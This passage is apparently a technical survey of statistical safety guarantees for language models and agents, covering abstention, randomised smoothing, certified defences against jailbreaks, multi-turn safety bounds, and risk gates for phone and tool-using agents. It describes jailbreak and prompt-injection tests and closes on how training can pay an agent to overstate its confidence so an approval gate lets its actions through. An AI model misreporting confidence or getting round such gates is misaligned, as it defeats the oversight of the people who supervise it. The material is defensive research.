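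The experiments tested seven language models on TriviaQA, using the spread of meanings among ten sampled answers as the score. The table gives average results for four of the models over 100 random splits of the data.

| Model | Error if it answers everything | Answered at a 5% target | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 94% | 100% |
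| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 52% | 85% |

The figures for the smallest model at the 5% target leave out 34 splits in which no threshold qualified, and those for Qwen2.5-7B leave out four. All of these models are small and well behind current ones, so the acceptance rates matter less than the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B make errors at nearly the same rate, yet Llama answers almost twice as many questions at the 5% target. It also answers more than Qwen2.5-14B, which is more accurate. At a strict target, how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones can matter more than the model's error rate.

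Dong and Shinnou also compared the exact bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that is looser when errors are rare. At the 5% target, Hoeffding's inequality yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models. Replacing it with the exact bound has no downside and lets the system answer more questions under the same guarantee.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem accounts for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure, δ, among the thresholds, which moderately increases the number of cases needed. With 100 thresholds, certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 7,600 accepted cases without an error, compared with 2,995 for a single threshold.

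They leave out this division in their experiments, citing fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm checks every threshold without stopping, so neither the theorem nor fixed-sequence testing covers it. In most of the tests this made no visible difference, and the average error stayed below the target. The exceptions were cases where hardly any threshold could pass. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, no threshold passed for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target in 86 of 100 splits, and the average error in the other 14 was 5.5%. When most calibrations fail, those that pass probably did so by luck, so a developer should not keep drawing new calibration sets until one passes.

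### Sets of answers and vaguer answers

When a model declines to answer, it withholds any useful information it could have given, and several methods try to preserve some of it. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) gives the user a set of answers, with a guarantee that the set probably contains an acceptable one. It first uses calibration questions to work out how many answers the model must generate per question. If even the largest permitted number is too few for a given risk level, the system abstains at that level. Otherwise, it uses conformal risk control to filter out doubtful answers.

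Each stage has its own limit. With limits of 5% for the first and 10% for the second, the set may lack an acceptable answer for at most 14.5% of questions. At those settings, Llama-3.1-8B's set lacked one for 13.2% of TriviaQA questions. Filtering at the 10% limit cut its average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. The guarantee covers only the set, so somebody still has to pick the right answer from it.

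A model that returns a set of possible answers can in effect decline to answer by including an entry for "everything else". The set is then certain to contain the truth but useless to the reader. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that users often ask for 90% coverage from a model that finds the right answer in a few tries only 60–70% of the time, so some of the sets must include this entry. They reduce the number of such sets by spending more of the model's attempts on questions where another attempt is likely to produce a new answer.

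A system can also choose between giving one answer, a set of possible answers or no answer. CAP, the method in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), makes this choice using two thresholds on the model's uncertainty. It sets both thresholds by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and reward. For a 34-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, CAP's sets averaged 1.9 answers, compared with 2.5 for a standard conformal method, and its reported coverage was 93%, compared with 97%.

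That 93% is weaker evidence than it looks. Tayebati and colleagues count an abstention as a success when it avoids a wrong guess, so their figure is not coverage in the usual sense. They also compute the reward on a test set, so the thresholds are fitted to the same data that should be used to check them. They acknowledge that learning may overfit or distort the conformal guarantee. A developer could avoid the problem by learning the policy on one dataset, freezing it, and then calibrating a final threshold on another.

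*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, has the model give a vaguer answer instead of none. A model that is unsure whether somebody was born in 1846 or 1847 could answer "in the 1840s". Jiang and colleagues treat a vague answer as a set of precise ones, which lets them use the conformal method to set how vague an answer should be for a given error rate. In their tests on two collections of factual questions, less specific answers were more often true. They also trained a model to adjust its own wording in this way. However, a bound on false statements does not make the answers useful, since "some time in the past" is hardly ever false. Vagueness is also of little help to an agent that has to act, such as the bill-paying assistant, which needs an exact amount rather than a range like ₹1,800 to ₹1,900.

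### Scores that rank answers badly

A conformal bound on joint error holds with any score, even a random one, but a bad score can make the system decline far more often than necessary. On TriviaQA at α = 10%, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried a plain count of the sampled answers that agreed with the first. The system declined every test question with either 300 or 800 calibration questions, so too many of the answers on which all ten samples agreed must have been wrong. With the finer score in the table above, which estimates the number of matches as a fraction, the system answered 35% of the questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues concede that an error can't be detected from agreement if the model is completely sure of it.

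Confidence scores can even be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Tayebati and colleagues measured how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. For the model Qwen-14B with a standard conformal method, the figure was 92% on a test of predicting what happens next in a scene, but 13% on a test about summaries of news articles. When the figure is that low, declining the low-confidence answers removes mostly right ones and raises the error rate among the rest. CAP raised the 13% to 35%, still worse than chance.

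### Groups and individual cases

A threshold calibrated on a mixture of those two tasks could meet its target on average while letting through most of the errors on summaries. Average accuracy can also hide a drop on one task. Compared with the standard method, CAP raised Qwen-14B's average accuracy over five tasks from 80.6% to 81.0% but lowered its accuracy on summaries from 64% to 58%.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) divides questions and answers into groups fixed in advance and adjusts the model's stated confidence within each, with a guarantee for every group. The method improved selective answering performance by up to 30%. But the developer has to know which groups matter, and each group needs enough calibration examples to meet the conformal rule's minimum.

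No method can use data alone to keep narrowing the groups until every individual case has its own guarantee. Suppose a rule guaranteed at most a 1% chance of a wrong payment for each bill, whatever the world is like. Take a bill that differs in some detail from every calibration bill. The calibration data fit a world in which the assistant reads this bill correctly and a world in which it always misreads it equally well, so the rule must behave the same way in both. In the second world, every payment of this bill is wrong, so the rule can let the assistant pay it at most 1% of the time. The same applies to every other new bill, so the assistant would have to decline at least 99% of them.

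Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a version of this result for prediction sets in 2014. A useful guarantee for a particular input therefore needs something besides calibration data, such as an assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes or a proof about how the model behaves near that input.

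## Proving safety for a limited set of inputs

A developer can prove how a classifier behaves near a particular image without knowing how it works inside. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put into its standard form. It has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy.
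2. Run the classifier on a first batch of copies and take the most common answer.
3. Run it on a second, larger batch, count how often that answer comes up, and use the exact binomial bound to get a lower limit p_A on its probability.
4. If p_A is above one half, return the answer with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise decline.

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ at 0.5, an image whose noisy copies get the same answer at least 99% of the time has a radius of about 1.16.

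The radius is a distance between images, calculated as the square root of the summed squares of the changes in pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A radius of 1 covers turning one value from black to white, or changing 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels out of 255. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a 224-by-224 colour image can change each value by less than one level.

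To see why the radius holds, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that would lose the most votes from this move, among all those that give the answer with probability p_A before it. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image. The move brings the image d closer to the boundary, and the answer's share of the votes falls to

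Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and any other classifier does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p_A alone is not enough to certify a larger radius. The proof needs no assumptions about the network, so it works for networks far too large to analyse directly.

### How much accuracy a radius costs

A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, and a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but nearly always wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The table compares the 2019 results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with those in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues,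 2025). Ordinary accuracy is the same system's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Radius | Certified, 2019 | Ordinary, 2019 | Certified, 2025 | Ordinary, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 40% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

A larger radius requires more noise, which hides details the classifier needs, so choosing σ means trading accuracy against radius. The 2025 system improves this trade-off. It cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, and its developers trained the classifier on the copies where the cleaning went most wrong. At a radius of 1, it is more accurate than the 2019 system both with and without the guarantee. But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested it on only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure could be off by up to ten percentage points.

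Another approach avoids sampling by building a network whose output provably cannot change faster than its input. One run of the network is then enough to calculate the radius from how far the top answer's score is ahead of the next. Such networks used to be small, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, this gained up to eight percentage points of certified accuracy over earlier networks of this kind.

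### The cap that sampling puts on the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, a finite sample cannot show that p_A is exactly 1. After n agreeing copies, with a permitted failure probability α, the lower limit on p_A is α^(1/n), which is the arithmetic of failure-free tests again. The largest possible radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With 100,000 copies and α at 0.001, this cap is about 3.8σ. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) calculate the same figure in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Using ten times as many copies raises the cap only to 4.3σ, and making a false certificate a hundred times less likely lowers it only from 3.8σ to 3.7σ.

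The cap shows an error in the 2019 results. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0, but with 100,000 copies that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.9. The 19% probably belongs to their model with σ = 1, whose ordinary accuracy is 44% rather than 57%.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Returning an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system declined to classify 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined 1%. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot make the smoothed classifier prefer another answer, but can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the system declines.

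*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports computing certificates up to 494 times faster on small devices. The method replaces most runs of the network with draws from a formula that approximates the network's behaviour under noise. The binomial bound then applies to the approximation, so the certificate's reliability depends on how closely the approximation matches the network, and the paper's accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

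### Images that lose the most

As noise increases, ordinary accuracy falls unevenly across classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) measured this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars. At σ = 1, it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships, its best class at that setting. A developer who raises the noise to guarantee a larger radius may make the system nearly useless for one kind of input.

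A common summary figure, the average radius over all test images, hides this. Sun and colleagues note that with σ at 1, raising p_A from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to an image's radius as raising it from zero to 76%. They found that training methods with better average radii than plain training on noisy images did better on easy images but worse on hard ones. They warn that a face recognition system could score well on average but never learn some people's faces.

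### Large images and other kinds of change

The ordinary distance used so far allows a big change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. A developer might instead want to cover any change of up to 8 brightness levels at every pixel. For a 224-by-224 colour image, such a change can measure 12.2 in the ordinary distance, four times the largest radius in the table. With the radius capped at 3.8σ, certifying a change that large would require noise with a standard deviation more than three times the whole range from black to white.

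Other kinds of noise do not remove the problem. Distances can be defined with any power p in place of the square, and as p grows they depend more on the largest single change. In 2020, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that for p above 2, and for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of values in the input. When the limit is on the largest single change, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in the same year that any noise that works for every possible classifier must grow correspondingly with d, until it obscures the image.

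Cohen and colleagues had noted that larger images tolerate more noise before a viewer can no longer tell what they show. This helps, but certified accuracy has already fallen to 29% at a radius of 3. The 2020 results also apply only to methods that treat the classifier as a black box, so they leave open what a developer could prove by using the network's structure.

### Certifying some inputs and not others

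A developer can choose to certify only some inputs. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes ACES, a system that uses a smoothed classifier for images that look easy to certify and a more accurate classifier, with no guarantee, for the rest. It chooses between them by comparing the smoothed model's uncertainty with a threshold. The table shows the ImageNet results at a radius of 1.

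| Threshold | Images sent to the certified model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 57.2% | 42.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and raises certified accuracy by 28.2 points. Going from a threshold of 0.3 to certifying everything lowers ordinary accuracy by 11.6 points and raises certified accuracy by only 3.

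ACES also certifies the choice of model, because otherwise an attacker could slightly alter an image so that it goes to the unprotected model. At a threshold of 0.1, this choice is provably stable at a radius of 1 for 31.8% of images, and the system is provably right on 89% of those. The other images still get an answer but no guarantee, which is a form of abstention. This protects people only if whoever uses the answers treats certified and uncertified ones differently, for example by letting only certified answers trigger an action.

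### Certificates for text

A developer can hide words in text at random, since text has no pixel values to blur. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The system makes many copies of a user's message and keeps k of its N tokens (words or pieces of words) in each. A language model judges each copy safe or harmful, and the system uses the majority judgment.

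If an attacker changes r tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

P₀ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of N. The verdict on such a copy stays the same, so the attacker can overturn at most a share 1 − P₀ of the votes. If the original verdict had a share p_A, it survives whenever p_A − (1 − P₀) is above one half. For a message of 100 tokens, that gives these limits:

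| Tokens kept in each copy | Edits certified if 95% of copies agree | Edits certified if all copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

A certificate against even a few edits requires the model to judge a message from a small fraction of its words. Cheng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to do this. In their tests, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for a method that scrambles characters. Their certificates are less convincing than these test results because the condition published in their paper is too lenient. It accepts a bare majority even when half the copies contain an edited token, and an attacker who controls half the votes can easily overturn such a majority.

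The character-scrambling method is SmoothLLM, which researchers introduced in 2023 with a certificate of its own. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are harmful. The certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with seven billion parameters and found that attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but did not stop working. In one of their fitted curves, the success rate after k changes is

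0.165 × e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

which is about 10% at ten changes and never falls below 4.3%. They therefore replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε" and estimate ε from such curves. In their worked example, a company that accepts ε = 5% for one type of attack sets k at 6 and uses ten copies to reach a 95% chance of blocking it.

The new assumption is more realistic, but the certificate then covers only known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured ε on attackers who do not adapt to the defence, and they expect a second, sturdier type of attack to need a higher k. If someone finds an even sturdier attack, the estimate of ε will be wrong, though every step of the proof will still hold.

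### Guarantees over a whole conversation

These certificates cover a single message, and a guarantee for each message weakens quickly over a conversation. If a model stays safe with probability at least p in each turn, whatever has happened before, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 95% per turn, which guarantees only about 60% over ten turns and 8% over fifty. At that rate, a developer who wants 90% for the whole conversation can allow only two turns. Allowing ten would require almost 99% per turn.

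Liu and colleagues prove that pᵏ is the best possible guarantee without further assumptions. They then assume that conversations fall into clusters and that a model is safer while a conversation stays within one cluster than when it moves to another. In their example, 90% per turn gives a guarantee of 12% over twenty turns. If 17 of those turns stay within a cluster at 98% each and three cross between clusters at 70% each, the guarantee rises to 24%.

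Liu and colleagues applied the method to six models, all now well behind the best, and assumed an attacker could change up to five characters per message. For GPT-4o, the bound was 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. For Llama 2, it fell from 36% over five turns to 2% over twenty. These bounds are too low to justify releasing anything. They are also less certain than a proof, because the researchers estimated the safety of each cluster from 100 samples and found the clusters in harmless conversations, which may not resemble the ones an attacker would steer towards.

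The compounding still matters for setting limits. Liu and colleagues suggest using their bounds to cap the length of conversations. A cap works only if the user cannot start a new conversation, since each attempt gives an attacker another chance.

### Whether small edits are the harm people fear

Someone who wants dangerous instructions can reword the request entirely, which changes nearly every token and puts it far outside any certified radius. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks of this kind work at the level of meaning, and they limit their formal claim to small edits. They also tested a strategy that begins with innocent questions and gradually escalates. Across the six models, 46% to 78% of conversations stayed safe for five turns, above the certified bounds in every case. This result is encouraging, but it comes from testing only one strategy.

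Edit certificates cover more cases than testing can. There are about 75 million ways to choose five tokens out of 100, even before counting the possible replacements, and a valid certificate covers them all. Some automated attacks search through small changes to a prompt, so a certificate may protect against them even if the search method is new. For an image system that reads road signs, slight tampering may be close to the harm the developer wants to prevent.

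In other tasks, a small edit should change the answer. Changing ₹1,850 to ₹8,850 on a bill alters one character, and an assistant proven to pay the same amount either way will pay at least one of the two bills incorrectly. Adding "not" to an instruction also changes the right response. A developer therefore has to limit the guarantee to edits that leave the right answer unchanged, and counting the changed characters or tokens in a text doesn't reliably identify those edits.

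Liu and colleagues propose measuring distance by meaning instead, and say their framework would need only a certificate for single messages that uses such a measure. This is a large requirement because software usually measures distance in meaning with another trained model. The guarantee would therefore assume that this model places harmful rewordings close to the original, including those designed to fool it.

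### Proofs about ordinary software

For conventional code, developers can prove properties that hold for hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones. A separate program can check each step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. But these proofs can take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

A less ambitious proof covers every input up to a set size. Bounded model checking is one way to get such a proof. A tool searches all possible runs of a program, up to a limit, for one that breaks a rule, such as by crashing with a memory error. If a complete search finds none, no input within the limit can break the rule. Testing could not check every input, because 16-byte inputs alone can take about 3 × 10³⁸ values.

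A developer can also enforce a size limit, since a few lines of code can reject a file that is too large. By contrast, a system cannot check how many words of a message an attacker changed, because it never sees the original. Suppose the bill-paying assistant opens attachments with a library that is proven free of memory errors for files of up to one megabyte. If the assistant refuses larger files, and the proof covers the way it uses the library, no attachment can cause a memory error in the library. Some users will have to shrink their scans or pay those bills themselves. The assistant could still misread a bill that opens correctly, so the developer still needs to restrict what it may do with what it reads.

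## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

An agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task, and most of them, such as opening an app or scrolling down a page, are harmless. Asking the user to approve every one would make the agent nearly useless. Developers therefore have a second model score the risk of each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system asks the user, tells the agent to reconsider, or stops the task.

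### A gate for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds such a gate for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Its scoring model, the Guardian, reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action. The action is included because "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" can appear on the same screen. When an action scores above a threshold set by conformal risk control, a slower model called the Diagnostician describes what looks wrong and chooses whether to ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or abort. In what *CORA* calls Goal-Lock, both models receive a fixed copy of the user's goal, with instructions to treat text on the screen as evidence and never as orders.

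Phone-Harm, a benchmark written to test the system, contains 150 tasks that could lead to harm, spread over 29 apps, and 150 harmless ones. In 50 of the harmful tasks the user asks for something harmful, in 50 a pop-up or message is meant to redirect the agent, and in 50 the agent could plausibly mishandle a harmless request, for instance by picking the wrong recipient. The benchmark labels each step by whether taking it would do harm. In the tests a language model judged this and was instructed to let a step pass when the evidence was insufficient, so it may have missed some harm.

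| | CORA, harmful tasks | Unguarded agent, harmful tasks | CORA, all 300 tasks | Unguarded agent, all 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps executed | 79.8% | 44.4% | 89.7% | 72.2% |
| Harmful executions, as a share of all steps | 4.37% | 3.58% | 2.19% | 1.79% |
| Harmful executions, as a share of executed steps | 5.34% | 6.42% | 2.44% | 2.48% |

Feng and colleagues call the top row "goal achievement", but it counts executed steps and does not show whether the agent finished the task. Their "over-intervention rate" is the share of steps sent to the Diagnostician, including those that should have been sent. It was 19.2% on the harmful tasks. On the harmless ones it was 0.4%, which is encouraging because the gate delayed only about one step in 240 when nothing was wrong.

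CORA's harm rate of 4.37% is higher than the 3.58% of the agent it guards, because CORA executed far more steps. Counting only executed steps, CORA's rate is lower on the harmful tasks, but the two are practically equal over all 300 tasks. The comparison is also unreliable. A gate that only blocks actions can't raise the share of executed steps from 44% to 80%, so something besides the gate must have differed between the runs. By the paper's definitions, the bottom row can never be lower than the one above it, yet for the GPT-5 baseline Feng and colleagues report 0.34% in the bottom row and 0.40% above it.

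Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On MobileRisk, a public set of recorded phone tasks, CORA flagged more of the dangerous cases than the unguarded agent did (76% against 44%), but also more of the safe ones (54% against 26%). On 20 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, AndroidWorld, the agent finished eight with CORA and six without, a difference too small to mean much.

### What the harm limit covers

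CORA sets its threshold by the same conformal rule as a model that declines to answer. The rule limits the joint error because it divides the number of harmful steps the gate would execute by the number of all calibration steps, including those the gate would stop. Feng and colleagues write that setting the limit to 1% ensures that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", but that describes a limit on the conditional error. If the gate lets half of the proposed actions through, up to 2% of the executed actions may be harmful without exceeding the 1% limit.

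In practice the gate lets most actions through, so the gap is small. Feng and colleagues also ran CORA on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% limit. Their percentages correspond to 967 executed steps, of which 26 were harmful. Those 26 steps were 2.4% of the proposed steps and 2.7% of the executed ones.

The gap is larger when the Diagnostician's decisions are counted too. At the same threshold, Feng and colleagues found that the system executed 1,003 steps, 61 of them harmful. That is 5.7%, above the 5% limit. Letting the Diagnostician reconsider the stopped actions raised the number of executed steps by 36 and the number of harmful ones by 35. The calibration had covered only the Guardian's threshold. To make the limit hold for the whole system, a developer has to calibrate the whole system, counting an action as executed no matter which model released it.

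The same steps show why a user should look at the curve before choosing a limit. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate alone executed 922 steps, 6 of them harmful. The 5% limit led to a threshold of 0.952, which added 45 executed steps, 20 of them harmful. Because the rule always picks the loosest threshold that meets the limit, a limit that sounds low can allow much more harm for little extra use.

### Calibrating whole tasks

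The steps of a task depend on one another. If an agent opens the wrong account at step 2, most of what follows will be wrong too, so a thousand steps from 50 tasks may provide little more evidence than 50 cases. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task in the same part of the data, which keeps near-copies of a calibration task out of the test, but they still count every step as a separate case in their formula.

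Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat a whole run of the agent as one case. Each step j gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T)

Small risks add up over a run, so ten steps that each score 0.02 give the run a score of 0.18. A run counts as a failure if any step failed, even if the final answer looks right. The conformal rule sets the highest score at which the system accepts a run. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, as long as whole runs are exchangeable.

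Opoku and Banahene compared this with a gate that scores only the final answer, which cannot detect when an answer that looks fine rests on a failed search or a faulty tool. They made retrieval less reliable partway through each test. The harm columns below show the share of runs after the change that had failed somewhere but that the gate accepted. The limit was 8%. The intervention columns cover the whole test.

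| Test | Accepted failures, final answer only | Accepted failures, whole run | Interventions, final answer only | Interventions, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 10.4% | 0.6% | 57% | 68% |
| Simulated mix of harder tasks | 10.4% | 0.3% | 75% | 85% |
| Retrieval on public questions | 31.7% | about 0% | 45% | 69% |
| Question-answering agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 59% | 58% |

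Some of this advantage is built in, since the final-answer gate was calibrated without the earlier steps. Still, in the bottom row, scoring the whole run removed most of the failures without any more interventions. In the other tests the system had to intervene more often, and a gate that intervenes in 85% of runs leaves little for the agent to do alone.

Calibrating on runs also takes more work. The bound is joint, like CORA's, so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration runs, and somebody has to check every step of each one. The method also counts no loss when the system intervenes, so it ignores earlier harm that stopping the agent cannot undo, such as a payment made at step 3 of a run stopped at step 15.

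Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run partway. Its guarantee covers false alarms, which go off while the risk is still acceptable, but not missed harms. They also extend the bound to conditions that have changed since calibration by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. In their own audit, this added a median margin of 67.5 percentage points to the limit, which makes the bound too loose to be useful even though the measured failure rate was only 0.3%.

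### Weighing consequence and reversibility

A gate that scores only the chance of an error ignores that a mistaken bank transfer can do more harm than a mistaken search. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the estimated chance that an action fails by an estimate of the failure's severity from 0 to 1. The system then chooses the response with the lowest combined total of remaining risk, computing time and disruption to the user. It can execute or automatically check any action, but its other options depend on whether the action is reversible. It can try out a reversible edit in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment). It can't do this with an irreversible transfer, but it can ask a person instead.

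Suppose three actions each have a 20% chance of failing. Using the simulation's values, a search with a consequence of 0.05 has a risk of 0.01 and goes ahead. A reversible edit with a consequence of 0.4 has a risk of 0.08 and goes to the sandbox. An irreversible transfer with a consequence of 0.9 has a risk of 0.18 and goes to the user.

The October 2026 simulation covered 6,000 tasks of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. All the gates in the table used the same amount of computing. A serious harm is a failed action with a consequence of at least 0.45.

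| How the gate allocates checks | Tasks with a serious harm | Tasks with no failed action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| By chance of failure | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| By consequence | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| By chance × consequence | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each task | 11.8% | 45.8% | 4.3% |
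| CASEL with automatic checks only | 15.5% | 46.6% | 0% |

Considering an action's consequences at least halves the rate of serious harm compared with ranking actions by their chance of failure. CASEL refers actions to a person about 30% less often than the simple product rule does, though it isn't the safest gate. Most of its gain comes from matching the response to how reversible the action is. Its advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues allowed it only automatic checks.

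The risk budget failed. Each unchecked action used up part of the task's allowance, and once that was gone, further actions needed a check. This wasted checks on harmless actions late in the task and left less compute for checking dangerous ones. The budget's guarantee also holds only if the estimated risk is never below the true risk, but the estimate was too low for 54% of the unchecked actions. Still, the budget version did no worse than ordinary CASEL set to ask a person equally often. ToolChain-CRC's score for a run also adds up small risks, so it may stop long tasks for similar reasons.

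All these figures depend on assumptions about how well people and checks work. In the simulation, human review removes 96% of failures, a sandbox 85% and an automatic check 58%. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every response, CASEL's rate of serious harm rose to 21%, which was still lower than the rate for a gate that ranks actions by their chance of failure. Approval helps less when the request is unclear. In a variant where one action in ten lacked information about what the user wanted, asking a clarifying question first cut CASEL's serious harms from 19.1% of tasks to 8.4%.

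### When 40,000 records certify nothing

Zhang and colleagues also tested a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Unlike CORA's, this guarantee limits the average loss among the actions that the agent executes without a check, weighting each failure by its consequence. To avoid dependence between steps, they took one random step from each of 40,000 simulated tasks. At 90% confidence, the lowest limit the method could certify was 1.4% of the worst possible loss per action, although the true average loss at that setting was only 0.35%. The agent executed 62% of its actions without a check at that setting. With 160,000 sampled steps, the method could certify a limit of 0.9%.

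Much of this difficulty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhang and colleagues use. It adds about one percentage point to the observed loss here, however rare losses are. Dong and Shinnou found the same weakness when certifying answers. A sharper version of the inequality is valid for the same kind of loss and tightens when losses are rare. It would certify a bound of about 0.5% from the same records. That is still far from the 0.1% a payment company might want, but it requires no more data and no further restrictions on the agent.

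### Rules that no score can override

A gate that adds several risk signals into one score can let good signals outweigh a disqualifying one. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, gives an example from a vendor's documentation, in which a gate quarantines a message when a weighted sum of signals reaches 0.6. If a message is judged 85% likely to be requesting login details, that signal adds only 0.38 to the sum, so the message gets through unless the other signals raise the total to 0.6.

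Zabolotnii compared such a score with hard gates, which block an action if any check fails, on constructed cases of coding agents proposing to change a file. With the weights and threshold from a published example, the score let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After tuning, it matched the hard gates on every case. If each signal is either on or off, and each is the only one on in some case, the two methods agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single signal is then enough to block the action.

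Hard gates work only for dangers that somebody has written a check for. When another company's model wrote new cases without seeing the gates, the hard gates and the tuned score each let through 35 of 79 harmful actions.

### The claimed trilemma

Some systems let an agent act alone only when its stated confidence is high enough. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) argue that such an agent cannot be fully helpful (choosing the most useful action), calibrated (stating its true chance of success) and autonomous (getting approval for everything it proposes) at once. It can have any two. If it chooses the most useful action and reports its confidence truthfully, it sometimes has to wait for permission. If it overstates its confidence, it can choose the most useful action and always get approval. It can also report truthfully and always get approval by sticking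 to easier actions that it is likely to get right.

The impossibility itself is almost a matter of definition. If the best action has a 70% chance of success and the gate requires 90%, a truthful report fails the gate. The more useful result concerns training. Suppose training rewards the agent for approved actions with weight w_A and penalises the squared error in its stated confidence with weight w_C. For an action with reward R and true chance of success p, and a gate that requires r, overstating pays when

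w_A R > w_C (r − p)²

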